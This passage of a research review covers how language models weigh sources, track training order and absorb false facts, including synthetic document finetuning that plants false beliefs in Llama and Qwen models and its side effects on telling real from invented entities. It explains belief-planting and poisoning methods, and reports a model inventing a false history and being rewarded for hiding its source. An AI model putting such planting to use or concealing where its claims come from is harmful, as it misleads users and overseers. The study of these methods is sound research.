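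The errors were also simpler than those on the web. Kim and colleagues chose each wrong value at random, so no single falsehood about a person appeared often. Websites often copy one another's mistakes, so training text from the web would be closer to Krestnikov's consistent errors. The documents also lacked information about where each claim came from, which a model could use to decide when to trust a claim.

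Zhao and Zhu tested this more directly and at a larger scale by changing the order of the training text for a real model. They trained Gemma 2 9B further on 5,324 facts that had changed between 2001 and 2023, such as the head coach of Tottenham Hotspur. When the recent facts were in chronological order, later updates took 1.8 times fewer steps than when the same text was shuffled. Compared with the original model, accuracy rose from 42 to 98 per cent on current facts and from 40 to 99 per cent on past years. But for changing facts that were not in the additional text, the model wrongly answered about a quarter of the questions about past years that it had previously answered correctly.

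The benefit of chronological order therefore extends to at least one model of this size. No comparable test exists for Kim's account of how models come to rely on memory or context. Such a test would require training two larger models on the same real text, with contradictions inside documents left in for one model and corrected for the other.

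## How training teaches a model which sources to trust about a name

Web text, unlike the biographies in Kim's experiments, often indicates its source, by name or through its style, and a model could use this to learn which sources are reliable. If encyclopedia articles usually agree with the rest of the training text and forum posts often don't, a new claim about Marie Curie might change the model's weights more when it comes from an encyclopedia than from a forum. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

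### Aliases and tags

The researchers gave famous people aliases, which were random strings such as "xyz". Short documents called definitions linked each alias to a person. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, in place of a named source such as "According to Wikipedia". This report calls them R, for reliable, and U, for unreliable. In the first stage of training, every definition tagged R was true and every one tagged U was false.

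The strings themselves gave no hint of this. The model could learn it only from separate documents, which asked and answered questions about the same aliases:

| Definition | Questions and answers in other documents | The definition is |
|---|---|---|
| R xyz Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen. When was xyz born? 1st century BC. | true |
| U abc Socrates | What did abc do? King. Where did abc live? The UK. | false |

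In stage two, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, such as "R bgn Darwin" and "U qwe Curie", without any questions. The researchers then asked it what bgn and qwe did. A model that had learned both definitions would answer "scientist" both times. In the paper's illustration, the model answers "scientist" for bgn but "king" for qwe, a sensible guess for an unknown name because the data included many royals.

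The full experiment used 4,000 people and six questions about each, covering gender, dates of birth and death, region, nationality and occupation. The researchers rounded most dates to a decade or century, because an exact birthday could identify a person even without a definition. Each tag introduced 1,000 people in stage one and 320 in stage two, and most of the remaining people served as controls. The model was a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion weights. The team repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds, each producing new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people, so a quirk of one string cannot explain the result.

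### Why there are two stages

Stage one training rewards the model for using the true definitions, since the definition of xyz as Cleopatra makes the answers about xyz easier to predict. On questions held back from training, the model did better for aliases with true definitions than for aliases with none. False definitions lowered its accuracy slightly, so it had learned some of them even though they didn't help it predict the answers in its training text.

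Stage two removes the incentive to learn Darwin's definition more thoroughly than Curie's, because its training text contains no questions. The model learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well. The test questions contain the alias but not the tag, so the model cannot use the tag as a cue while reading the question, whereas it can use a source label in a prompt. If it still answers better about bgn than about qwe, stage one must have changed what the model learns from a definition.

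Krasheninnikov and colleagues found this effect, which they call implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because ordinary training produced it without a procedure designed for the purpose. They describe the differences as "small but significant". The gap between the tags was wider when they asked for the person directly, with questions such as "What is the name of bgn?", although the model got fewer of these right overall.

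In stage two, the team defined another 320 people with a tag that the model had never seen. On naming questions, the model named these people more accurately than those introduced by the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they merged the two stages into one. The two-stage result supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The model learned more from the reliable source than from the unreliable one, but on naming questions the reliable source had no advantage over an unknown one.

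### When a tag predicts the truth less well

Few real sources are always right or always wrong. The team therefore varied how often the reliable tag introduced a true definition in stage one, and how often the unreliable tag introduced a false one. When both rates were 50 per cent, the tags gave no information about whether a definition was true, and the model treated them alike. As the tags became more informative, the difference in how the model treated them grew.

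At 95 per cent, the model followed the reliable tag's occasional false definitions more than the unreliable tag's occasional true ones when asked to name a person. It did so even though the questions and answers in its training text contradicted the false definitions. If this carries over to real text, a rare mistake about Curie in a good encyclopedia could affect a model more than a correct statement on a bad website.

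### Model size and batch size

The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models with 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. The researchers expected this, because a model can only learn that "abc" is not Socrates if it has learned something about Socrates. They found the same effect in Llama 2 7B and in larger versions of GPT-Neo, another open model family. T5 showed it for people but apparently not for films and books, where Pythia had shown it.

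The effect can occur without previous knowledge of the world. The team also trained a very small model from scratch on aliases for numbers and on questions about whether an alias's number appeared in a list, and found a weak but statistically clear effect. The effect also occurred in an image-recognition network trained on grids of handwritten digits.

The effect weakened with a larger batch size, which is the number of documents the model processes before each change to its weights. It practically disappeared when almost the whole training set formed a single batch. The model's answers also became less accurate in general, so the larger batches may have impaired learning as a whole.

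### Word order and the reversal curse

The definitions in the main experiment put the tag first, then the alias, then the person. The team tried all six possible orders:

| Order | Example | Effect on questions about attributes | Effect on naming questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, alias, person | R xyz Cleopatra | yes | yes |
| Alias, tag, person | xyz R Cleopatra | yes | yes |
| Alias, person, tag | xyz Cleopatra R | weaker | no |
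| Person before alias (three orders) | R Cleopatra xyz | no, with one unexplained exception | no |

The poor results when the person comes before the alias match the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". The sentence "Cleopatra xyz" teaches a model to produce "xyz" after "Cleopatra", but a question about xyz requires it to go from "xyz" to "Cleopatra". Similarly, a model trained on "Marie Curie was born Maria Skłodowska" may give Curie's original name correctly but fail to identify Maria Skłodowska if its training text never had the names in the other order.

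The order "xyz Cleopatra R" avoids this problem, but the model has already predicted "Cleopatra" by the time it reaches the tag, so the tag cannot affect that prediction. This is an inference from how training works, but it would explain why the effect was weak or absent. A source given at the end of a sentence, as in a footnote, may teach a model less about whom to trust than one introduced with "According to" at the beginning.

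### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that the model learned what the tags mean. If it learned that R means "is" and U means "is not", stage two contains the sentences "bgn is Darwin" and "qwe is not Curie", and a model should learn different things from them. In a 2024 post with the same title as the paper, Krasheninnikov objects that this does not explain why the model changes how it updates its weights, since it could just use the meanings when a tag appears in its prompt. The team also ran stage two alone with the real words "is" and "is not" as tags. This produced only part of the effect, as the model absorbed the "is" sentences better when asked for names but not when asked about attributes such as nationality.

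According to the selective-retrieval hypothesis, the difference arises when the model answers. The model stores the two kinds of definition slightly differently, and in stage one it learns to retrieve only those introduced by R. It then stores new definitions alongside the old ones of the same kind and continues to ignore those introduced by U.

To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes to tell from the model's activations which tag had introduced the alias in a question. The probes did no better than guessing when the definitions were in the standard order, but they succeeded when the alias came before the tag. Implicit meta-learning occurred in both cases, so the model probably does not need to recall the tag when it answers. A simple probe can miss information, but Krasheninnikov concludes in his post that the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete as stated.

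The gradient-alignment hypothesis places the difference in training itself. The gradient of a document shows which change to each weight would most affect how well the model predicts that document. If a definition and a question have similar gradients, learning the definition also improves the answer to the question. The team measured their similarity with

alignment = (g_def · g_question) / (‖g_def‖ · ‖g_question‖)

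which is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. After stage one, but before the model had read any stage-two text, the new definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with their questions than those with the unreliable tag. Learning "R bgn Darwin" would thus move the weights further towards the answer "scientist" than learning "U qwe Curie" would.

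Training in small batches is known to favour weights for which the gradients of different batches agree, and this tendency weakens as batches grow. The batch-size result fits this pattern but is inconclusive because of the general loss of accuracy. A different measure, the squared distance between the gradients, showed no difference or the opposite difference, probably because the gradients for the reliable tag were larger. The gradient alignment is still the best evidence for any of the three explanations, since the team found it before stage two began. It shows what stage one changed but does not explain why ordinary training makes that change.

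### How later work read the result

The study first appeared in October 2023 as *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks*. "Out-of-context" meant that the model used information from its training documents rather than from the prompt. Many readers found the term confusing, and the team dropped it before presenting the paper at ICML in 2024. Other researchers kept using it.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the effect as inference to an explanation. In stage one, the model sees answers that fit one source's statements and contradict the other's, and the sources' reliability is a hypothesis that explains this pattern. The paper credits Berglund and colleagues with a similar finding in 2023. In related 2024 work, Allen-Zhu and Li put a fixed string in front of useful training documents, and the model then answered questions about those documents better. They defined usefulness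 by how often the training text covered a document's subject, not by whether other documents agreed with it.

The alias experiment used small models that are now old, and trained them on short, artificial sentences. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that an important next step is a test on the kind of text that real models learn from.

### Style as a sign of reliability

Most web pages do not begin with a tag, but newspapers, novels and social media posts differ in style. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model prefers some styles over others when texts contradict each other. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of facts. In one version, written like a newspaper article, Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing in 2012. In another, which opens with "Once upon a time", she was born in Paris in 1803.

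The team trained Llama 2 7B on five differently worded biographies for each version of the facts. It then compared the probabilities of short statements from the two versions and counted how often each style's version was more probable. A score of 50 per cent means no preference.

| Comparison | Share of tests in which the first style won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
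| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% |
| Correct spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |

The model moderately favoured formal styles and correct spelling, though how much depended on the attribute. It favoured newspapers over novels in 80 per cent of tests on birth dates but only 55 per cent of those on employers. The results were similar when the test statements were written like a novel, so the model was not simply favouring biographies that resembled the test. Two Chinese models, trained on translated biographies, also favoured newspapers over social media. In the Pythia family this preference grew with model size, reaching 77 per cent in the version with 6.9 billion weights.

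The model might favour formal text when sources conflict simply because such text is easier to learn from. When Li, Cao and colleagues trained it on each style separately, with no conflicting facts, it learned faster from newspapers and scientific reports. They nevertheless propose that style serves as a sign of reliability, because newspapers agree with other documents more often than novels do in ordinary training text, and models learn to favour text that other documents support.

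A test of the proposal used two invented groups of newspapers, and each biography began with "According to" and a newspaper's name. For some people, nine additional biographies supported the version from group A and one supported the version from group B. For other people, the model saw only one biography from each group. After training, it favoured group A's version for these people too, although nothing else in the text supported it. When the additional biographies were evenly divided, the model had almost no preference.

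The same method worked with a less obvious cue. Every biography cited the same newspaper, *Global News*, but those in group A came from volumes numbered below 1,000 and those in group B from later volumes. The model learned to prefer the group with more support, which required comparing numbers instead of relying on a particular name. In another test, when the newspaper's name came at the end of a biography, the model's internal vectors did not separate the two groups of newspapers as they did when the name came first. This agrees with the weak results for definitions that ended with a tag.

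When the team trained the model with equal support for newspapers and novels, the model favoured neither, and when novels had nine times as much support, it favoured novels. Agreement with other documents can therefore create a preference for a style or reverse it. The experiment does not establish that the original preference for newspapers arose this way, because the team only finetuned existing models and did not control the text of their main training.

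### Reliability or popularity

Li, Cao and colleagues rewarded agreement with the majority, not accuracy. The nine supporting biographies could all have been wrong, and the model would still have learned to prefer the newspaper that matched them. Similarly, websites that copy one another and repeat a particular source's claims about famous people could make a model more receptive to that source's claims about somebody else. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the related concern that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could make an unreliable source look consistent.

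Neither experiment gave the model a way to check whether agreeing documents were independent. It is also unclear how well full-scale training teaches models which real sources are reliable. When Ashkinaze and colleagues named news outlets in prompts, the outlets' reliability barely affected how much models changed their answers, but this did not test what models learn from an outlet during training.

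### Traces of when a model learned a name

Training text can also contradict itself because one document is newer than another. A model that recorded when it learned each claim could, in principle, use this to choose between conflicting claims. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for such a record. They gave 16,000 famous people random aliases, divided them into six groups and finetuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another. The training text contained questions and answers about the aliases but no definitions, and nothing in it indicated the order of the groups.

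The team then asked the model about the aliases and averaged its activations for each group. The six averages lay almost in a straight line along one direction, in the order of training. A probe distinguished aliases in the first group from those in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, even on aliases it had not been trained on. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate. When the team trained the model again on one of the earlier groups, that group moved to the most recent end of the line, which suggests that the direction mainly reflects when a name last appeared in training, not when it first appeared.

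How recently a name appeared in training is only part of the explanation. After 30 more passes through all six groups in mixed order, the probe still distinguished the first group from the last with about 63 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. More training on a group also moved that group towards the recent end. The team found that the size of the activations and the model's confidence could not fully account for the result. A direction that separated familiar from unfamiliar aliases also put the six groups in order, so the known-entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found may be part of a more graded signal.

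The record of when a model was trained on something is much weaker for individual facts. In another experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes could identify the stage in which a given question appeared only about 60 per cent of the time, and mixed training erased this signal completely. A model might therefore keep a trace of when it was last trained on text about Curie, but almost none of when it was trained on the claim that she was born in Lisbon.

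It is also uncertain whether models ever use this trace of training order. After finetuning on the task, a model trained in two stages could identify which stage an alias came from with 80 per cent accuracy, so the information is available to it. But the six groups shared no names and did not contradict one another. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger suggest putting contradictory statements in different stages as a next step, which could show whether the model favours the more recent claim and whether the trace contributes to that.

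## How deeply a model absorbs false facts it is trained on

After enough training on documents that give Lisbon as Marie Curie's birthplace, a model will answer "Lisbon" when asked where she was born. It may have learned only a new answer to that question, or it may also direct tourists to Lisbon to see her childhood home and defend the claim when challenged. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) call this difference belief depth in *Believe It or Not*. They test whether a model uses a false fact in related tasks, whether it maintains the fact when challenged, and whether its internal vectors for the fact resemble those for true facts.

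### Forty thousand false documents

In synthetic document finetuning, a language model first writes several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim is true, including background and consequences. From this description, it generates a large number of news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents, and then revises them. Researchers then finetune a chat model to predict the text of these documents, as in ordinary training on web pages.

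For their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one fact per copy of the model. They trained each copy on 40,000 false documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents for one fact cost about $80 to generate. Every false document began with the same tag, which the model received as input but was not trained to produce.

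The tag and the web pages kept the model from bringing up the planted fact when it was irrelevant. Without them, a model trained on a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug when asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy.

The team compared this method with two that take less compute. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts meant to make the false fact as convincing as possible, and the team used the best one. For direct weight editing, the team split the description of the false world into short statements and inserted them with AlphaEdit, one of the editing methods Zhao and Zhu tested.

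### Three tests of belief depth

One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. To see whether the model used this fact, the team asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The team used another language model to classify each answer as consistent with either the false fact or the true one, and left out unclear answers.

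The team challenged the model by telling it that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text that stated the false fact, and had Claude argue against the fact for four turns.

For the third test, the team trained a probe on the model's internal vectors for true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then checked whether the probe classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false. A stricter version used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts planted. The team trained probes to separate the false facts from the true ones and tested each probe on a fact left out of its training.

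| Method | Use in related tasks | Under challenge | Ordinary probe | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mostly false version | Often gives up the false version | Resembles a true fact | Usually detected |
| AlphaEdit | Mostly true version | Mostly true version | Little resemblance | Usually detected |
| Synthetic documents | Mostly false version | Mostly keeps the false version | Resembles a true fact | Most plausible facts undetected |

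The least plausible facts were an exception for both prompting and finetuning on synthetic documents. The two methods gave similar results on related tasks, and only the challenges clearly separated them. Testing only related tasks would therefore suggest that a good prompt changes a model as deeply as finetuning on 40,000 documents.

More time to reason did not help Qwen3 32B recover the truth. For six of the facts planted in it, the model reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, and the share of false answers hardly changed. The model switched between the true and false versions while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

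### A golfer and the law of gravity

One planted fact is that the American golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf, a rival to the PGA Tour. He actually joined in 2022, so this contradicts the model's training text, but it doesn't contradict anything the model has learned about how the world works, since other golfers did refuse. Another planted fact is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth instead of the quarter given by Newton's law. This contradicts physics textbooks and much else that depends on Newton's law.

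Facts of the Johnson type generally survived all the challenges. The strict probe failed to detect three of five such facts and all the false facts about events after the model's training ended. The false cube law of gravity was much more fragile. A model trained on this law used it to solve physics problems, and the law affected the model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But the model could identify the law as false when the team showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the text.

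The probability the model assigned to a false claim before finetuning was a good predictor of how deeply it absorbed the claim. Across the 24 facts, the probability of the false option in two-choice questions explained about 60 per cent of the variation in absorption on most tests. The model's ratings of how plausible the claims were predicted absorption less well.

In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment called "Value Them Both", which would have removed protection for abortion rights from the state constitution. In the false story, the amendment is called "Value the Unborn" and passes by 52 to 48 per cent. In the published answers, the finetuned model still answered that the amendment had passed, even after being warned that it had been finetuned on something false. The prompted model and the one edited with AlphaEdit both answered that it had been defeated.

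The finetuned model still describes recognisably the same vote, with the right state, month and subject, but its name, result and consequences have changed. The model seems to have the right entity with the wrong attributes, and two other results support this reading. The ordinary probe classified the true version of most planted facts as false, which would be unexpected if the model had only learned about a second vote or a second Dustin Johnson. The finetuned models also gave the false version about equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although they had trained only on English documents, so the false fact seems to be attached to the subject and not just to the English wording.

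The tests suggest that the entity stays fixed, but they do not establish it. An experimenter would also have to ask about facts that the documents left unchanged, such as whether Johnson won the Masters in 2020, and check that the refusal had not spread to other golfers. Unchanged answers would be good evidence that only one attribute had changed. The experimenter cannot assume this result, because Zhao and Zhu found that most of the damage from editing a person's employer was to other facts about the same person.

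### Number, variety and apparent reliability

The team trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The models typically learned the false version between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, though the least plausible facts needed more. For plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as writing new ones. For one implausible fact, however, training for the same number of steps on only 2,000 different documents reduced the share of false answers to open questions from 80 to 50 per cent.

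To test the effect of variety, the team kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different instructions it used to generate them. At one extreme, all 40,000 paraphrased the same description. Paraphrases were enough to change the model's answers to direct questions, but the model used the false fact much more often in related tasks when the documents were varied. A false claim about Curie that websites copy almost word for word might therefore affect what a model says about her birthplace but little else.

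*From Style to Facts*, a study of finetuning on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, found that facts generalised much better from questions and answers than from articles, and that the models did poorly at using newly learned facts in reasoning with several steps. Slocum and colleagues found that training on conversations worked as well as training on documents if the model learned to predict both the user's and the assistant's words, but less well if it learned to predict only the assistant's. The two studies used different models, facts and tests, so the effect of format is still uncertain.

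It made surprisingly little difference whether the team rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known and credible, fictional but believable, or missing altogether. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but also made the documents more generic. Stating the false fact directly and keeping every document consistent with the same story helped most.

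This is consistent with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tag experiment, in which the training text showed which tag was reliable. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, all the sources agreed, so training gave the model no basis for weighting some more heavily than others.

Even an explicit warning usually failed to stop the model from absorbing false facts. The team began each document with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened the model's belief in only the least plausible facts, although the model easily recognised the warning when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Training on conversations in which the model was instructed to pretend that a fact was true prevented it from absorbing the fact. The team suspects that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

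### False facts supplied in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new training run for every false fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts and put each document's fact in a special tag before it. They then put new false facts in the tag and asked the model questions about them.

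The belief rate is the share of answers that rely on the false fact without citing the prompt as its source, in either the answer or the reasoning before it. The original model, which had not been trained on the false facts, scored 0.09 on simple questions about them. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. For false claims from two public collections, it was about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and about 0.6 after 4,000.

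In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on the false fact in 30 per cent of answers, but did so without mentioning the prompt in only 8 per cent. Its low score therefore does not mean that it rejected nine false facts in ten, and much of the gain from training came from no longer attributing the fact to its source. Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, acted on about 90 per cent of the facts after training on 1,000 or more, but the rate at which it did so without mentioning the prompt never exceeded 20 per cent.

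A model can change other facts about an entity to fit a false one. In one example, the false claim in the tag was that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the user objected that, according to Apple's own history, it was founded in Cupertino in 1976. A version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights replied that Gates had stepped down as head of Microsoft two years earlier to start Apple, and that a later rebranding of the Cupertino headquarters had caused the confusion. The company in this answer still makes the iPod and the iPhone, so it is recognisably Apple. But the model invented a new career for Gates to defend the claim, which spread the error to a second entity. It also dated Apple's logo to 1977 and assigned it to "the original Apple Computer", as if there had been two companies.

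The trained models gave up a false fact more easily than models finetuned on that fact alone, both when Sutradhar and Roger asked questions that assumed the true version and when they told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted the false one. In a test with 80 facts, the original Qwen3-8B still asserted the false fact after two objections in 0.6 per cent of conversations, and the model trained with tags did so in 47 per cent. Further training that rewarded the model for using the fact and penalised it for mentioning the prompt raised this to 55 per cent. That reward makes the belief rate harder to interpret, because a model could earn it by hiding where the fact came from.

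The pair therefore also looked inside the model. At each token, they converted its internal vectors into the words those vectors made more likely, and counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" or "wrong". Just after a false fact in the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words, compared with 0.007 after a true fact. The trained model averaged 0.013 after false facts and 0.010 after true ones, so it apparently no longer distinguished between them.

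But a model that expresses no doubt about a statement may not believe it. When the false statements were in the system prompt without the tag, the count was also far lower in the trained models (0.31 to 0.34) than in the original (1.74), so training had made the models less sceptical of the system prompt in general. In the model trained with tags alone, the count also did not predict which false facts would survive the two objections.

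### Real and invented names

False documents often mention people, companies and places that do not exist. A model that learns to treat these as real might also become more likely to treat other names as real. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) called this problem reality drift and developed a test for it. Sutradhar and Roger adapted that test.

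The test gives the model a question such as "Is the Ondari River real or fictional?", followed by the start of an answer, "It is". For each entity *e*, it compares the probabilities of the next word:

p(e) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

Sutradhar and Roger averaged this over three wordings and three system prompts, and then calculated

separation = mean p(e) for 24 real entities − mean p(e) for 24 fictional entities

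Each fictional entity was matched with a real one of the same type, such as the invented Ondari River with the Irrawaddy in Myanmar. A score of 1 means that the model distinguishes the two groups perfectly, and 0 means that it does not distinguish them at all. A second set used famous fiction, such as Hogwarts, which the model knows from its training. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, along with those of Nutter and colleagues for the two larger models, before and after finetuning on false documents.

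| Model | Invented entities | Famous fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.94 → 0.62 | 0.99 → 0.93 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.87 → 0.31 | 0.85 → 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 → 0.23 | 0.87 → 0.50 |

The Qwen3-8B figures after finetuning are averages over 25 models, each trained on one false fact. The single model that Sutradhar and Roger trained with tags did better, with scores of 0.84 and 0.99. The 25 models were as sure as before finetuning that real entities were real, but the average probability they gave that invented entities were real rose from 0.01 to 0.34.

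Nutter and colleagues trained the other two models on documents about an AI system with an unusual trait, such as a strong concern for animal welfare. Qwen3-14B then gave Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance of being real, up from 1 per cent, and gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53 per cent chance, up from 3 per cent. The documents had nothing to do with either of them. When the team instead planted five ordinary false facts in Qwen3-14B, the score for invented entities fell only to 0.67, close to the result for Qwen3-8B. The damage seems to depend heavily on what the documents are about.

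This loss also makes planted beliefs harder to measure. After training, Qwen3-14B gave the invented entities in its training documents a 95 per cent chance of being real, but it also gave unrelated invented entities a 59 per cent chance. Part of the 95 per cent may therefore reflect a general tendency to answer "real".

The change inside the model is less clear. In Qwen3-14B, a probe for truth also showed real and invented entities moving closer together, but mainly because the real ones scored lower. Their average fell from 76 to 60 per cent, while the average for invented ones rose only from 45 to 50. The probe evidently measures something different from whether the model answers "real", so the first result alone does not show that the model now represents Harry Potter as a living person. Such training may also disturb the features for familiar names that Ferrando and colleagues found,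 but neither team examined them.

Starting each false document with a tag, as Slocum and colleagues did, roughly halved the probability that Qwen3-14B gave to unrelated fictional and invented entities. It also weakened the trait that the documents were supposed to teach. Nutter and colleagues propose another remedy, called grafting. They train the base model on the false documents and add the resulting change in its weights to the finished chat model:

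grafted weights = chat model's weights + change learned by the base model

The grafted models accepted the entities in the documents at least as readily as the directly finetuned models did, but their scores for unrelated invented entities were 0.70 for Qwen3-14B and 0.66 for Llama, compared with 0.31 and 0.23 after direct finetuning. The planted trait was weaker in the grafted models, especially Llama. In one training run on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, grafting avoided only 37 per cent of the damage.

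To test whether false documents always cause this damage, the team also trained a base version of Qwen3-14B on them and then finetuned it for conversation. This model accepted the entities in the documents too, but its probability for unrelated invented ones was only 5 percentage points higher than in a model never trained on the documents. Training on false text about invented people and companies therefore need not make a model accept other invented entities if it comes before conversational finetuning. However, this model's documents were mixed with ordinary web text, while the directly finetuned model was trained only on false ones, so the order of training may not fully explain the difference.

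### Is "belief" the right word?

Slocum and colleagues take their idea of belief partly from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that to have a belief is, roughly, to behave in ways that the belief would explain. On this view, a model that uses a false fact in code, estimates and arguments believes it in the sense that matters for predicting its behaviour. Their online summary even uses the phrase "genuine beliefs". Sutradhar and Roger are more careful, and say that a model believes a fact only in the sense that it behaves as if it does.

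There is good evidence that finetuning a model on a false fact does more than teach it to pretend the fact is true. Slocum and colleagues compared finetuned models with an unmodified model that was told to pretend. The unmodified model gave the false version in answer to ordinary questions, but much less often when a wrong answer would have caused somebody real harm. In those situations, models finetuned on facts like the Johnson story kept to the false version far more often.

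The word "believes" fits the gravity model less well. The model uses the cube law in calculations but rejects it when asked to check a text, so whether it "believes" the law depends on the question. People can be inconsistent in this way too. A single belief score would hide the inconsistency.

The internal evidence is also ambiguous. A probe that separates planted facts from true ones might be detecting disbelief or traces of the training documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise. Slocum and colleagues also planted true facts to control for this, but they accept that a detectable difference does not prove disbelief.

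Resistance to challenge is an especially doubtful sign of belief, because a reasonable person who wrongly thought the Kansas amendment had passed would change their mind on seeing the official count. The finetuned models often switched to the true account when a simulated web search returned it. But the original model switched about as easily to the false account when search results supported it, so the true fact was no more firmly fixed in the original model than the planted fact was in the finetuned ones.
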